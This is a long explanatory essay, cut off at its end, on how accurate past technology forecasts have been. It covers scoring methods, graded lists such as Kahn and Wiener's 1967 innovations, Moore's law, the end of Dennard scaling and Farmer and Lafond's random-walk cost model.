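# Forecasting AI over the next decade: why technology trends have been easier to predict than products and applications

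## What a platform trend is and how old forecasts are graded

Technology forecasting tries to predict how machines and techniques will develop and how people will adopt them. Most forecasts about computing predict either a trend, such as how fast computation will get cheaper, or the use of a product, such as when people will be using a particular device.

A *platform trend* is the movement over years of a broad measure of technology that many products share, such as the price of computation or the number of transistors per chip. An *application prediction* is a claim that a particular product or use will exist, work or spread widely by a stated time. Somebody in 1985 could forecast cheaper processors without knowing whether they would end up in telephones, cars or thermostats, but to forecast a pocket telephone with a screen, they had to know that and get the year right as well.

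"Exist, work or spread" covers both capability and adoption. *Capability* is what a system can do in a test, and *adoption* is the spread of a working technology into ordinary use. A program may translate as well as a professional in a test while courts go on hiring interpreters for years, so a prediction that "machines will handle translation by 2010" could be graded right or wrong depending on whether the grader is judging capability or adoption.

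Official definitions of technology forecasting tend to group different kinds of prediction together. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) includes predictions of a technology's invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion. The methods differ, though. Forecasters can usually predict a platform trend by extending past data, but the Council warns that this works only while the forces that shaped the trend stay roughly the same. A new product often has no past data to extend, so the organisers of a forecast ask experts instead.

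Many of these expert exercises end in a *consensus forecast*, the central forecast of a group, usually its median. The best-known procedure for producing one is the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation set up to assist the US Air Force. The organisers send each expert a questionnaire, circulate an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, and invite everyone to revise their answers. After several rounds, the answers should converge. Agreement does not make a forecast accurate, and some researchers think the pressure to agree suppresses useful information.

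The last term is *lead time*, the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. A forecast made in 1990 about the year 2000 has a lead time of ten years.

### Scoring a forecast

Finding out which kind of forecast comes true more often requires checking predictions against events. One could object to grading forecasts for accuracy at all, since the National Research Council holds that a forecast succeeds if it leads to a better decision than people would have made without it. That standard is sensible for a ministry dividing a research budget, but it doesn't measure how often forecasts come true.

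The simplest check is the *hit rate*, the share of a set of forecasts that graders judge correct. People usually quote this figure for old lists of forecasts. For example, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred innovations in 1967, and a later panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, according to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002).

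Hit rates can mislead, as weather forecasters learned early. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley reported on his twice-daily forecasts of whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions of the United States. He claimed that 96.6 percent of them were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts the dispute that followed. A critic named Gilbert pointed out that, because tornadoes are rare, forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored about 98 percent.

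Gilbert's imaginary forecaster is a *baseline*, a simple rival forecast to compare with the real one. "Nothing will change" and "the past trend will continue" are common baselines. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from an Australian weather-research centre, reports that Finley's forecasts were a 36 percent improvement in accuracy over random chance. This comparison shows that he had some skill, which the 96.6 percent figure alone could not show.

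A hit rate also leaves out how confident the forecaster was. Two people may each get half their predictions right, but if one claimed to be 90 percent sure every time and the other 50 percent, only the second was realistic about how much they knew. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about seven in ten of them happen.

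The usual measure for forecasts with probabilities attached comes from meteorology too. It takes its name from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For an event that either happens or does not, the Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance:

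- The event happens: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- The event does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who gives 90 percent to ten events, nine of which happen, gets an average score of 0.09. Answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Whether 0.09 is a good score depends on how hard the ten events were to predict. If they were ten sunrises, anyone could have scored close to zero. Calibration has the same weakness, since a person who gives heads a 50 percent chance on every toss of a fair coin will be well calibrated but provide no useful information. A score means little until it is compared with a baseline's score on the same questions.

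### Why the evidence on long-range forecasts is thin

Even with these tools, forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s are hard to grade. Luke Muehlhauser tried something close to grading them for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, to learn how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be and how far to rely on them. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that past forecasting exercises teach very little, and he gave seven reasons.

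The most basic problem is vague wording. His lists include a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by the year 2000, which anyone can check against the atmospheric record. A 1964 forecast that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991 is harder to grade. Early computer networks were growing from the late 1960s onwards, so the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether the grader takes "wide access" to mean thousands, millions or billions of users.

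Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to grade, because suitable data may be missing. In 1967, a forecaster expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who tried to check this found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely put numbers on their confidence. At best they write "likely" or "possibly", and readers interpret these words very differently. In a story Muehlhauser repeats, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance", and the man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Calibration and Brier scores require numerical probabilities, so graders of old technology forecasts mostly have to use hit rates instead.

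His fourth reason is the lack of a baseline. Hardly anyone at the time polled ordinary educated people on the same questions or recorded what a straight-line extension of the trend would have predicted. Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate. Many exercises had no plan for checking the results, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind even the most prominent ones never checked.

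The two remaining obstacles make it hard to draw lessons from a good score. Few studies have a design, such as a randomised trial, that can isolate what made some forecasts better than others. Old exercises are also often of doubtful relevance to new ones, because the questions, methods and forecasters' training all differ.

Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up to *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a retrospective study whose transparency he had liked. The follow-up covered only long-range forecasts and aimed for at least 400 of them. It shows how much can go wrong in grading, because the graders treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. Muehlhauser lists some of the results in the notes to Open Philanthropy's original edition of the review. A forecaster in 1978 had expected 55.2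 percent of Canadian women of working age to be in registered employment in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 percent, which most people would call close, but the graders marked the forecast wrong because the rate had already passed 55 percent in 1985. They also marked a 1975 description of the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985 as wrong by 13 years, because the antennas were in place by 1972.

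These oddities matter for any comparison between trends and products. Trend forecasts usually predict a quantity, while product forecasts usually predict when something will arrive, and a grading scheme designed for one can badly misgrade the other. In the Canadian case, the scheme recorded an error of about three percentage points as a timing error of five years. A scheme can also err in the other direction by giving broad claims high scores only because they are vague.

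Of Muehlhauser's seven obstacles, the missing baseline is probably the most serious here. He warns against comparing forecasters who worked on different phenomena, since one of them may have had the easier job. When the aim is to find out which phenomena are easier to predict, that difference in difficulty is what graders need to measure. They can do so only if they judge both kinds of forecast equally strictly and at the same lead time, which old records seldom allow.

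### Accuracy as lead time grows

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting studies come nearest to avoiding these problems. From the 1980s onwards, he asked experts carefully worded questions, had them answer with probabilities and scored the answers. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compared short-term forecasts, of one or two years, with longer ones, mostly of three to five.

The experts in this work were not very good at forecasting one year ahead, and they were only a little worse at five. According to the figures that Open Philanthropy reprints, the average gap between their probabilities and actual frequencies rose from roughly 15 percentage points on the short-term questions to roughly 16 on the longer ones. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16 percent to about 13. A popular summary, that expert accuracy declines "toward chance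 five years out", overstates this decline. The phrase comes from a later book that Tetlock wrote with Dan Gardner.

A much longer test became possible only when the 25-year forecasts fell due. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of whether particular countries would openly become nuclear powers and whether particular borders would change by force, treaty or secession. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters what they call a sporting chance. The table shows the average Brier scores, where lower is better. "Specialists" means specialists in the topic of that row.

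| Topic | Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status | Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status | Baseline: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | Baseline: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

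The five-year nuclear scores show why baselines matter. The forecasters scored 0.03, slightly worse than the 0.02 for predicting that nothing would change. The 25-year border forecasts had a worse score, 0.15, but comfortably beat their baseline. They also beat a tougher baseline that assigned every case the true frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

Accuracy fell with lead time on both topics, and error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear status. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, scored the same forecasts on how well they separated cases that happened from those that did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The nuclear specialists' score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at twenty-five. On borders, the scores of both specialists and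 non-specialists fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

Tetlock and colleagues favour an explanation from a commentary by Treisman: the spread of nuclear weapons stayed predictable for much longer than border changes because its causes work more regularly. A country needs certain technical means and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can go through them, but borders change in too many different ways for that. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and two topics are too few to test it.

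There are other reasons for caution, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The 1988 round had 13 forecasters and the 1997 round had 34. They spent about a minute on each country and gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 percent of all their answers were zero. Only three countries changed nuclear status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so a different outcome in one or two places would have changed the scores considerably. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, notes that the material covers only two slow-moving topics.

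Tetlock's studies cover politics and economics, including elections, growth rates, defence budgets, wars and borders. They don't measure how well people foresee the price of a chip or the sales of a gadget. It seems safe to assume only that technology forecasts also tend to become less accurate as lead time grows, at a rate that depends heavily on the subject. Comparing a three-year product forecast with a twenty-year trend forecast is therefore as much a comparison of lead times as of kinds of forecast.

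Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the lead time had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data. They also compared the forecasts with random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find that comparison convincing, so it is hard to say how much skill the forecasters had.

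## A 1967 list of one hundred innovations for the year 2000

Richard Albright reported in 2002 that forecasts about computers had come true more often than forecasts about other technologies, a pattern Fye and colleagues later found as well. Albright had asked a panel to grade the hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967.

Kahn became known as a nuclear strategist at RAND. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, and a few years later he began to turn from military strategy to the long-range future. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), Kahn and Wiener based their book on five years of the institute's work. They called their hundred innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". The list ranged from business computers to human hibernation and artificial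 moons for lighting large areas at night. The only deadline was the end of the century, so an innovation that arrived in 1970 would count the same as one that arrived in 1999.

### Albright's panel

For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright recruited eight judges from industry and universities, with experience across a range of sciences. They worked independently and rated the items on a five-point scale:

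- 1, "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that has come true
- 2, "Okay": a good prediction that has come true
- 3, "Not Yet": it might still happen but has not
- 4, "Oops": just wrong
- 5, "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the ratings and counted an item as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. By that rule, about 45 percent of the hundred items were accurate.

Under this rule, a single "Not Yet" could fail an innovation that the other seven judges thought had arrived. If all seven rated it "Okay", the average would be 2.125, and the item would pass only if at least one of them changed their rating to "Bingo". The scale mixes up whether an innovation arrived with how good the prediction was. Muehlhauser also notes that averaging is technically improper for ratings that only put items in order, though he guesses that it made little difference to the overall result.

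Albright then sorted the items into nine fields: infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. No other field did better than about 50 percent.

Albright's abstract doesn't give the number of items in each field, but a hundred items across nine fields average about eleven per field. If computing had eleven, a score of about 80 percent would mean nine were correct, and judging two of those nine differently would lower the score to 64 percent. The highest score among nine small groups also tends to be partly luck. A gap of 30 points or more is still large, but it needs checking against other collections of forecasts.

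The overall figure of 45 percent depends heavily on who does the grading. Muehlhauser reports that Albright's judges differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had happened, although he does not give their individual totals. Others have since graded the list on their own. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston who had worked with Albright and says he graded strictly, found that 49 percent had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close. Rantanen (2007), an engineer turned science journalist, counted only about 20 of the hundred as having happened and thought the rest had either failed or were unclear.

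One item behind this disagreement is the first on the list, which predicted many uses for lasers and for masers, their microwave counterparts. Albright's panel rated it among the four best predictions. Rantanen did not count it as a success, because people used lasers less than Kahn and Wiener had predicted.

### Broad wording and the computing items

Muehlhauser reprints the four items the panel rated best and the four it rated worst. The numbers in brackets are Kahn and Wiener's.

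| Best rated | Worst rated |
|---|---|
| Cheap high-capacity communication, worldwide and local (71) | Human hibernation for months or years (35) |
| "Pervasive business use of computers" (74) | Nuclear explosives for mining, power and other purposes (27) |
| "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" (82) | Cheap and fairly effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles (79) |
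| Many uses for lasers and masers (1) | Human hibernation for hours or days (19) |

Three of the four best items concern computers or communication, and two of those are very broad. Kahn and Wiener did not define "pervasive", and no plausible definition would have made the item about business computers false by 2000. On communication, they suggested satellites, lasers or "light pipes" as possible means, without committing to any of them. Both items are close to platform trends. To get them right, a forecaster had to foresee that computing and communication would become cheap and common, but not which products people would buy.

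The item on satellite broadcasts is much narrower, since it names a transmitter, a receiver and a place. The judges agreed about it more than about most items, and Muehlhauser thinks this was because its meaning was clear. Rantanen's short list of successes also includes "Simple inexpensive home video recording and playing", which describes a household product fairly precisely. So at least some narrow forecasts about electronics came true.

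Broad wording did not guarantee a forecast a good rating. The laser and nuclear explosives items both list several uses for a technology that already existed in 1967. The laser item lists eight, including cutting, welding and measuring, and the nuclear explosives item lists four. The panel rated the laser item among the best four and the nuclear explosives item among the worst. Vague wording could even hurt an item under Albright's rule, because judges who read it differently would give different ratings and pull the average above 2. Muehlhauser gives "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills" as an example of an item that divided the panel.

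Measuring how much of the 80 percent came from broad wording would require comparing the ratings of broad and narrow computing items, but neither Albright's abstract nor Muehlhauser's note has ratings for every item. These examples only suggest that broad wording helped but was not the whole explanation.

The list is also hard to use for comparing trends with products, because most of the items known from these accounts are application predictions, including the successful ones about satellites and video recorders. Albright compared applications in one field with applications in others. His explanation for the difference is that the power of computing and communication technology was already rising steadily in 1967 while its cost fell. If he is right, the list shows that products are easier to forecast when they depend on a steady trend in the underlying technology, but not that trends are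 easier to forecast than products.

### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

Kahn and Wiener wrote that for every innovation on the list, one could find a "responsible opinion" that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, usually long before. They added that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". They did not attach a probability to each innovation, but they came unusually close for forecasters of their time.

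Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. Only about 45 did, which would make them badly overconfident. For comparison, he cites a review of studies in which untrained people answered general knowledge questions. When those people said they were 90 percent sure, they were right about 70 to 80 percent of the time.

Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that 90 to 95 of the items each had a good chance, perhaps between 65 and 90 percent, since "a great likelihood" is weaker than certainty. On this reading, they need not have expected nearly all of such radical and specific predictions to come true, which Muehlhauser finds hard to imagine they did.

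He still prefers the harsher reading because Kahn and Wiener followed the main list with 25 "less likely but important possibilities", which they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds from 1:5 to 5:1 correspond to probabilities from about 17 to 83 percent. If every item on the main list was more likely than that, each must have had a probability above 83 percent.

This argument assumes that Kahn and Wiener thought every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the shorter one. They may only have meant that the main items were more likely on the whole, in which case some of them could have had probabilities of 60 or 70 percent. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, though Muehlhauser found hundreds of statements in it that read most naturally as predictions.

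Kahn and Wiener's Brier score depends on how their list is read. If they had given every item a 90 percent chance and 45 of the 100 came true, their average score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. At 65 percent, the lowest figure in the milder reading, it would be about 0.29. Both are worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50 percent.

So by Albright's grading, the forecasters were overconfident under either reading, though how overconfident is uncertain. If a more generous grader counted all of Hines's near misses as successes, 74 of the hundred innovations would have come true, which fits the milder reading well but still falls short of 90. As with most forecasts from that period, there is no poll of their contemporaries to use as a baseline.

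### The field difference in other collections

The closest thing to a repeat of Albright's study comes from the military. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements from five 1990s sources about the technology of land warfare in 2020. The sources included a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer.

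Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts, with four to ten of them rating each one on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A forecast counted as entirely true if the predicted system had passed its tests and demonstrations, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. Kott and Perconti then settled on a single score for each forecast, giving extra weight to the scientists who knew the subject best.

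The average score was 0.76. Statements about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Sensing and information collection scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons aimed at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

Part of that low score comes from pairs of forecasts that contradict each other, so at least one in each pair had to be wrong. Four of the nine statements in the weapons group form two such pairs. In one, a forecaster expected aircraft to carry high-power lasers by 2020, while another said that laser weapons would not be available on air or ground platforms. The other pair was about electromagnetic guns. If exactly one forecast in each pair was right, removing both pairs would raise the average for physical technologies only from 0.65 to about 0.67, so most of the gap would remain.

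Kott and Perconti also tested whether chance could explain the gap. If half-true forecasts count as successes, 36 of the 38 informational forecasts succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. If the two groups were equally predictable, a difference that large would arise by chance about 0.4 percent of the time. The figure rises to 3.5 percent if a forecast must be more than half true to count as a success. These percentages probably make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because Kott and Perconti ran the test after noticing the pattern in the same data, although Albright's earlier result had given them a reason to expect it.

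Fye and colleagues instead checked when the events predicted in about 300 technology forecasts happened. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 percent of the lead time on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did. The abstract does not give how much better the forecasts about computers and robots did.

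The follow-up that Muehlhauser commissioned uses the same 30 percent rule. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) took 761 gradable forecasts with lead times of at least ten years from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. The success rate was 37 percent for technology, 41 percent for demographics, 40 percent for natural resources and 18 percent for the economy. Only the rate for the economy differed from the others by a statistically significant amount. Mullins does not separate computing from other technology in these results, so they neither support nor contradict Albright's finding.

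*The Year 2000* was one of the 16 documents, and 12 of its 32 checked forecasts (37.5 percent) succeeded. Those forecasts came from the whole book and included ones about population and the labour force, so the figure is not a new assessment of the list of one hundred innovations.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about changes in the technology itself, and experts in a subject did no better than other people. The abstract includes no sample size or comparison between fields. Even so, the result suggests that forecasters find it easier to predict a technology than its effects on the people who use it.

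| Study | Forecasts | Lead time | Test of success | Overall result | Result by field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | Up to 33 years | Average panel rating of 2 or lower | About 45% | Computing about 80%, others 50% or less |
| Wise | US predictions, 1890–1940 | Not stated | Fulfilled or on the way | Under 50% | Not stated |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Up to 20 years | Within 30% of lead time | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | Computers and robots better |
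| Mullins | 435, on six subjects | 10 years or more | Within 30% of lead time | 35% | Technology 37%, computing not separate |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, on land warfare | 20–30 years | Working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% | Information 87%, physical 65% |

The three studies that single out computing or information technology found a difference in the same direction, but their estimates of how accurate long-range forecasts are overall differ widely. Kott and Perconti's average is more than five times the success rate that Fye and colleagues found for lead times above ten years.

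Much of that gap probably comes from how they treat events that happen earlier than forecast. Mullins checked a forecast from a 1964 RAND study that soldiers would be using a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in service since 1942. Under the 30 percent rule, this forecast is wrong by decades. Kott and Perconti would mark it entirely true, because their rule requires only that the system exist by the deadline. Similarly, Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened, while forecasts from quantitative methods were more accurate about dates.

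Kott and Perconti also made their forecasters' task easier by leaving out statements too vague to assess and by grading whether a technology worked, not whether armies had adopted it. But they made it harder by deleting the forecasters' qualifications. If someone had written that a technology might be possible by 2020 given enough progress in research, Kott and Perconti graded that as a plain claim that the technology would be available.

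The two studies that use the 30 percent rule reached different results on lead time. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply beyond ten years. Mullins found almost no change, with success rates of 34 percent for ten-year forecasts, 33 percent for those between 11 and 20 years, and 36 percent for longer ones. The rule may obscure a decline in accuracy because it allows an error of three years in a ten-year forecast but nine years in a thirty-year one.

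Mullins calculated that a random guess would satisfy the rule about 12 percent of the time for a ten-year forecast and 32 percent for a thirty-year one. The ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, but the longest forecasts had a success rate of 36 percent, barely better than the guessing rate at thirty years. Mullins compared all the forecasts with a single guessing rate of 21 percent, which makes the longest ones look more skilful than they were.

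The result in Mullins most relevant to comparing trends with products is that forecasts extending numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, against 16 percent for forecasts based on expert opinion. But each figure depends heavily on one document, so the gap is weaker evidence in favour of trends than it appears. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, which contained several predictions of things that already existed. Half of the successful trend forecasts came from one NASA document, *Outlook for Space*. In the other two documents that used numerical trends, 19 of 50 forecasts (38 percent) succeeded, the same rate as for forecasts from mathematical models.

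These success rates all leave out technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than the problems with their grading, because an army can suffer as much from failing to foresee a weapon as from investing in one that never arrives. The omission could also affect the comparison between fields, because a field that produces many unexpected products may still score well if graders look only at the products forecasters listed.

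## Moore's law and the cost curves of 53 technologies

Mullins's evidence for trend forecasts depended heavily on a single NASA document. A stronger test would apply one forecasting rule to many technologies and count every miss. Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran such a test in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They took their rule from Moore's law, the best-known platform trend in computing. Today the law usually means that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years.

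### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He wanted to know how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the chip and its package over more of them, but it also makes the chip more likely to be faulty, so past a certain number the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that number was about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. He also expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970.

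Moore drew his line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's article *1965*. His forecast for 1975 was still close. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings from 1965 to 1975 instead of the ten he predicted. His figure was therefore about double the actual number, but the industry was only about a year behind his schedule.

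Moore also predicted applications in the same article. He wrote that integrated circuits would lead to home computers ("or at least terminals connected to a central computer"), automatic controls for cars and "personal portable communications equipment". All of these now exist, but he gave no dates, so nobody can judge his timing.

By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) he asked whether the doubling would continue. Annual doubling since 1959 amounted to an increase of about 65,000-fold, which he split into three causes:

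- larger chips: about 20-fold
- finer lines and narrower spaces between them: about 32-fold
- better design, which he called "device and circuit cleverness": about 100-fold

Moore saw no reason for the first two to slow down soon. But designers had already filled most of the wasted space on a chip, and he thought better design could increase the component count by at most another factor of four. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s, and chips to hold several million components within ten years.

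The two-year rate was about right for a long time. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* gives a figure of about 125 million for a Pentium 4 desktop processor from 2004, or one doubling every 2.1 years since 1971. A Core i7 desktop processor from 2014 had about 1.4 billion, or one doubling every 2.9 years over that decade. Larger chips than desktop processors were on sale, so the 2.9-year figure may exaggerate the slowdown.

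### Clock speeds and the end of Dennard scaling

Forecasters did much worse with clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001) contains 15-year forecasts of both clock speeds and transistor counts. In it, 839 experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States tried to reach a consensus. The roadmap's clock speeds, as reproduced in Kahng (2002), rise from 1.7 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles per second) in 2001 to 6.7 in 2007, 11.5 in 2010, 19.3 in 2013 and 28.8 in 2016.

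Both forecasts can be checked against the same two desktop processors from Semiconductor Engineering. The table's transistor forecasts are for high-volume processors.

| | Forecast for 2004 | Pentium 4 (2004) | Forecast for 2013 | Core i7 (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 193 million | About 125 million | 1,546 million | About 1,400 million |
| Clock speed | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 19.3 GHz | 4.4 GHz at most |

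The clock speed forecasts were good two or three years ahead. Design & Reuse, a chip industry website, reported in 2001 that processor makers were reaching the 2.1 GHz that the 1999 roadmap had forecast for that year, and the 2001 forecast for 2004 was about right too. But the 2014 processor ran at less than a quarter of the speed forecast for 2013, although it had only about 10 percent fewer transistors than forecast. The ITRS had forecast that chips would pass 4.4 GHz by 2005, so clock speeds were about nine years late. Some IBM processors ran slightly above 5 GHz, still far below the forecast.

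The transistor forecast did well partly because ITRS expected growth to slow. It assumed that manufacturers would keep their chips the same size, so transistor counts would double only every three years. At the old rate of doubling every two years, the roadmap's 97 million transistors in 2001 would have grown to about 6.2 billion by 2013, more than four times the number on the 2014 chip.

Clock speeds had risen for decades because of *Dennard scaling*, a relation that the engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues described in 1974. A transistor that switches on and off uses power in proportion to C × V² × f. C is its capacitance, which determines how much charge it must move, V is the voltage and f is the switching frequency. Suppose engineers make every dimension 1.4 times smaller and lower the voltage by the same factor:

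- Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4.
- Voltage squared falls by a factor of about 2.
- Frequency can rise by a factor of 1.4.

Each transistor uses half the power and takes up half the area. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times faster, without getting any hotter.

This worked only as long as engineers could keep lowering the voltage. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off. To run fast at a lower voltage, a transistor must also switch on at a lower voltage, which makes the leakage rise steeply. Once the voltage stops falling, the same shrinking and speeding up halves each transistor's area but leaves its power unchanged, so the chip produces twice as much heat per square millimetre. By 2007 processor power had levelled off at about 120 watts because of the cost of packaging and cooling. The National Research Council's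 *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes the industry's move towards parallel computing, in which several processors share the work, to these power limits.

Engineers knew about the problem long before it stopped clock speeds from rising. The forum post *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* traces the warnings back to Dennard's 1974 paper, which said that leakage would not shrink along with everything else. A 1995 paper that Dennard co-wrote concluded that leakage would remain manageable until 2004. In 2001, the year of the ITRS forecasts, Intel's Patrick Gelsinger told a chip conference in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* that Moore's law looked healthy for another decade but that the industry faced "fundamental power limitations". Nobody knew whether engineers would find a way around them.

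The roadmap's forecasts changed slowly. According to the forum post, the 2005 edition still forecast that clock speeds would grow by about 17 percent a year until 2022. The 2007 edition, citing power constraints, cut the growth rate to about 8 percent, starting at 4.7 GHz. Even the lower rate implied about 8 GHz by 2014.

It may be unfair to treat the ITRS figures as pure forecasts, because they were partly targets for researchers, and targets can help bring about the progress they describe. The contributors marked in red the values that nobody yet knew how to achieve in manufacturing, and warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to regard every number as certain. When the forum post's author asked Dennard whether the old projections had been too ambitious, he replied, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

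Still, the same experts, with the same lead time, predicted transistor counts well but clock speeds badly. Both are platform trends, so even a broad measure with a long history of steady growth can be hard to forecast if the physical process behind it is about to reach its limit.

### Hindcasting the 53 technologies

Moore's law is famous because it lasted, and the rise in clock speeds is famous because it stopped, so neither can show how a typical trend behaves. Farmer and Lafond used *hindcasts*, which forecast from a past date using only the data available then and compare the forecast with what happened. Most of their data came from a database of technology costs at the Santa Fe Institute.

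They began by taking the natural logarithm of each technology's cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. If y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, their model is:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the *drift*, the average yearly change. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by roughly 10 percent a year. The last term, n(t), is a random shock that averages zero and has a standard deviation of K, so K measures how irregular the trend is. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

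The traditional approach is to fit a straight line through all the past data and assume costs will return to it after a bad year. In a random walk, costs don't return to the line. If a shortage makes memory chips 20 percent more expensive than expected, the forecaster starts again from the higher price and expects the usual rate of decline from there. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short lead times.

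To forecast τ years ahead, they took the latest cost and extended the recent drift:

forecast of y(t + τ) = y(t) + d × τ

The estimated drift, d, is the average change over the last m years, or [y(t) − y(t − m)] / m. It depends only on the first and last costs in that period, because the costs in between cancel out.

A forecast of this kind can go wrong in two ways:

- **New shocks.** Each future year adds a shock with variance K², so τ years add K²τ.
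- **A wrong drift.** The estimate d averages m yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecaster multiplies d by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives K²τ²/m.

Adding the two gives the error variance:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first part is larger at short lead times, but the second grows faster and overtakes it once τ exceeds m, meaning that the forecast covers a longer period than the past data.

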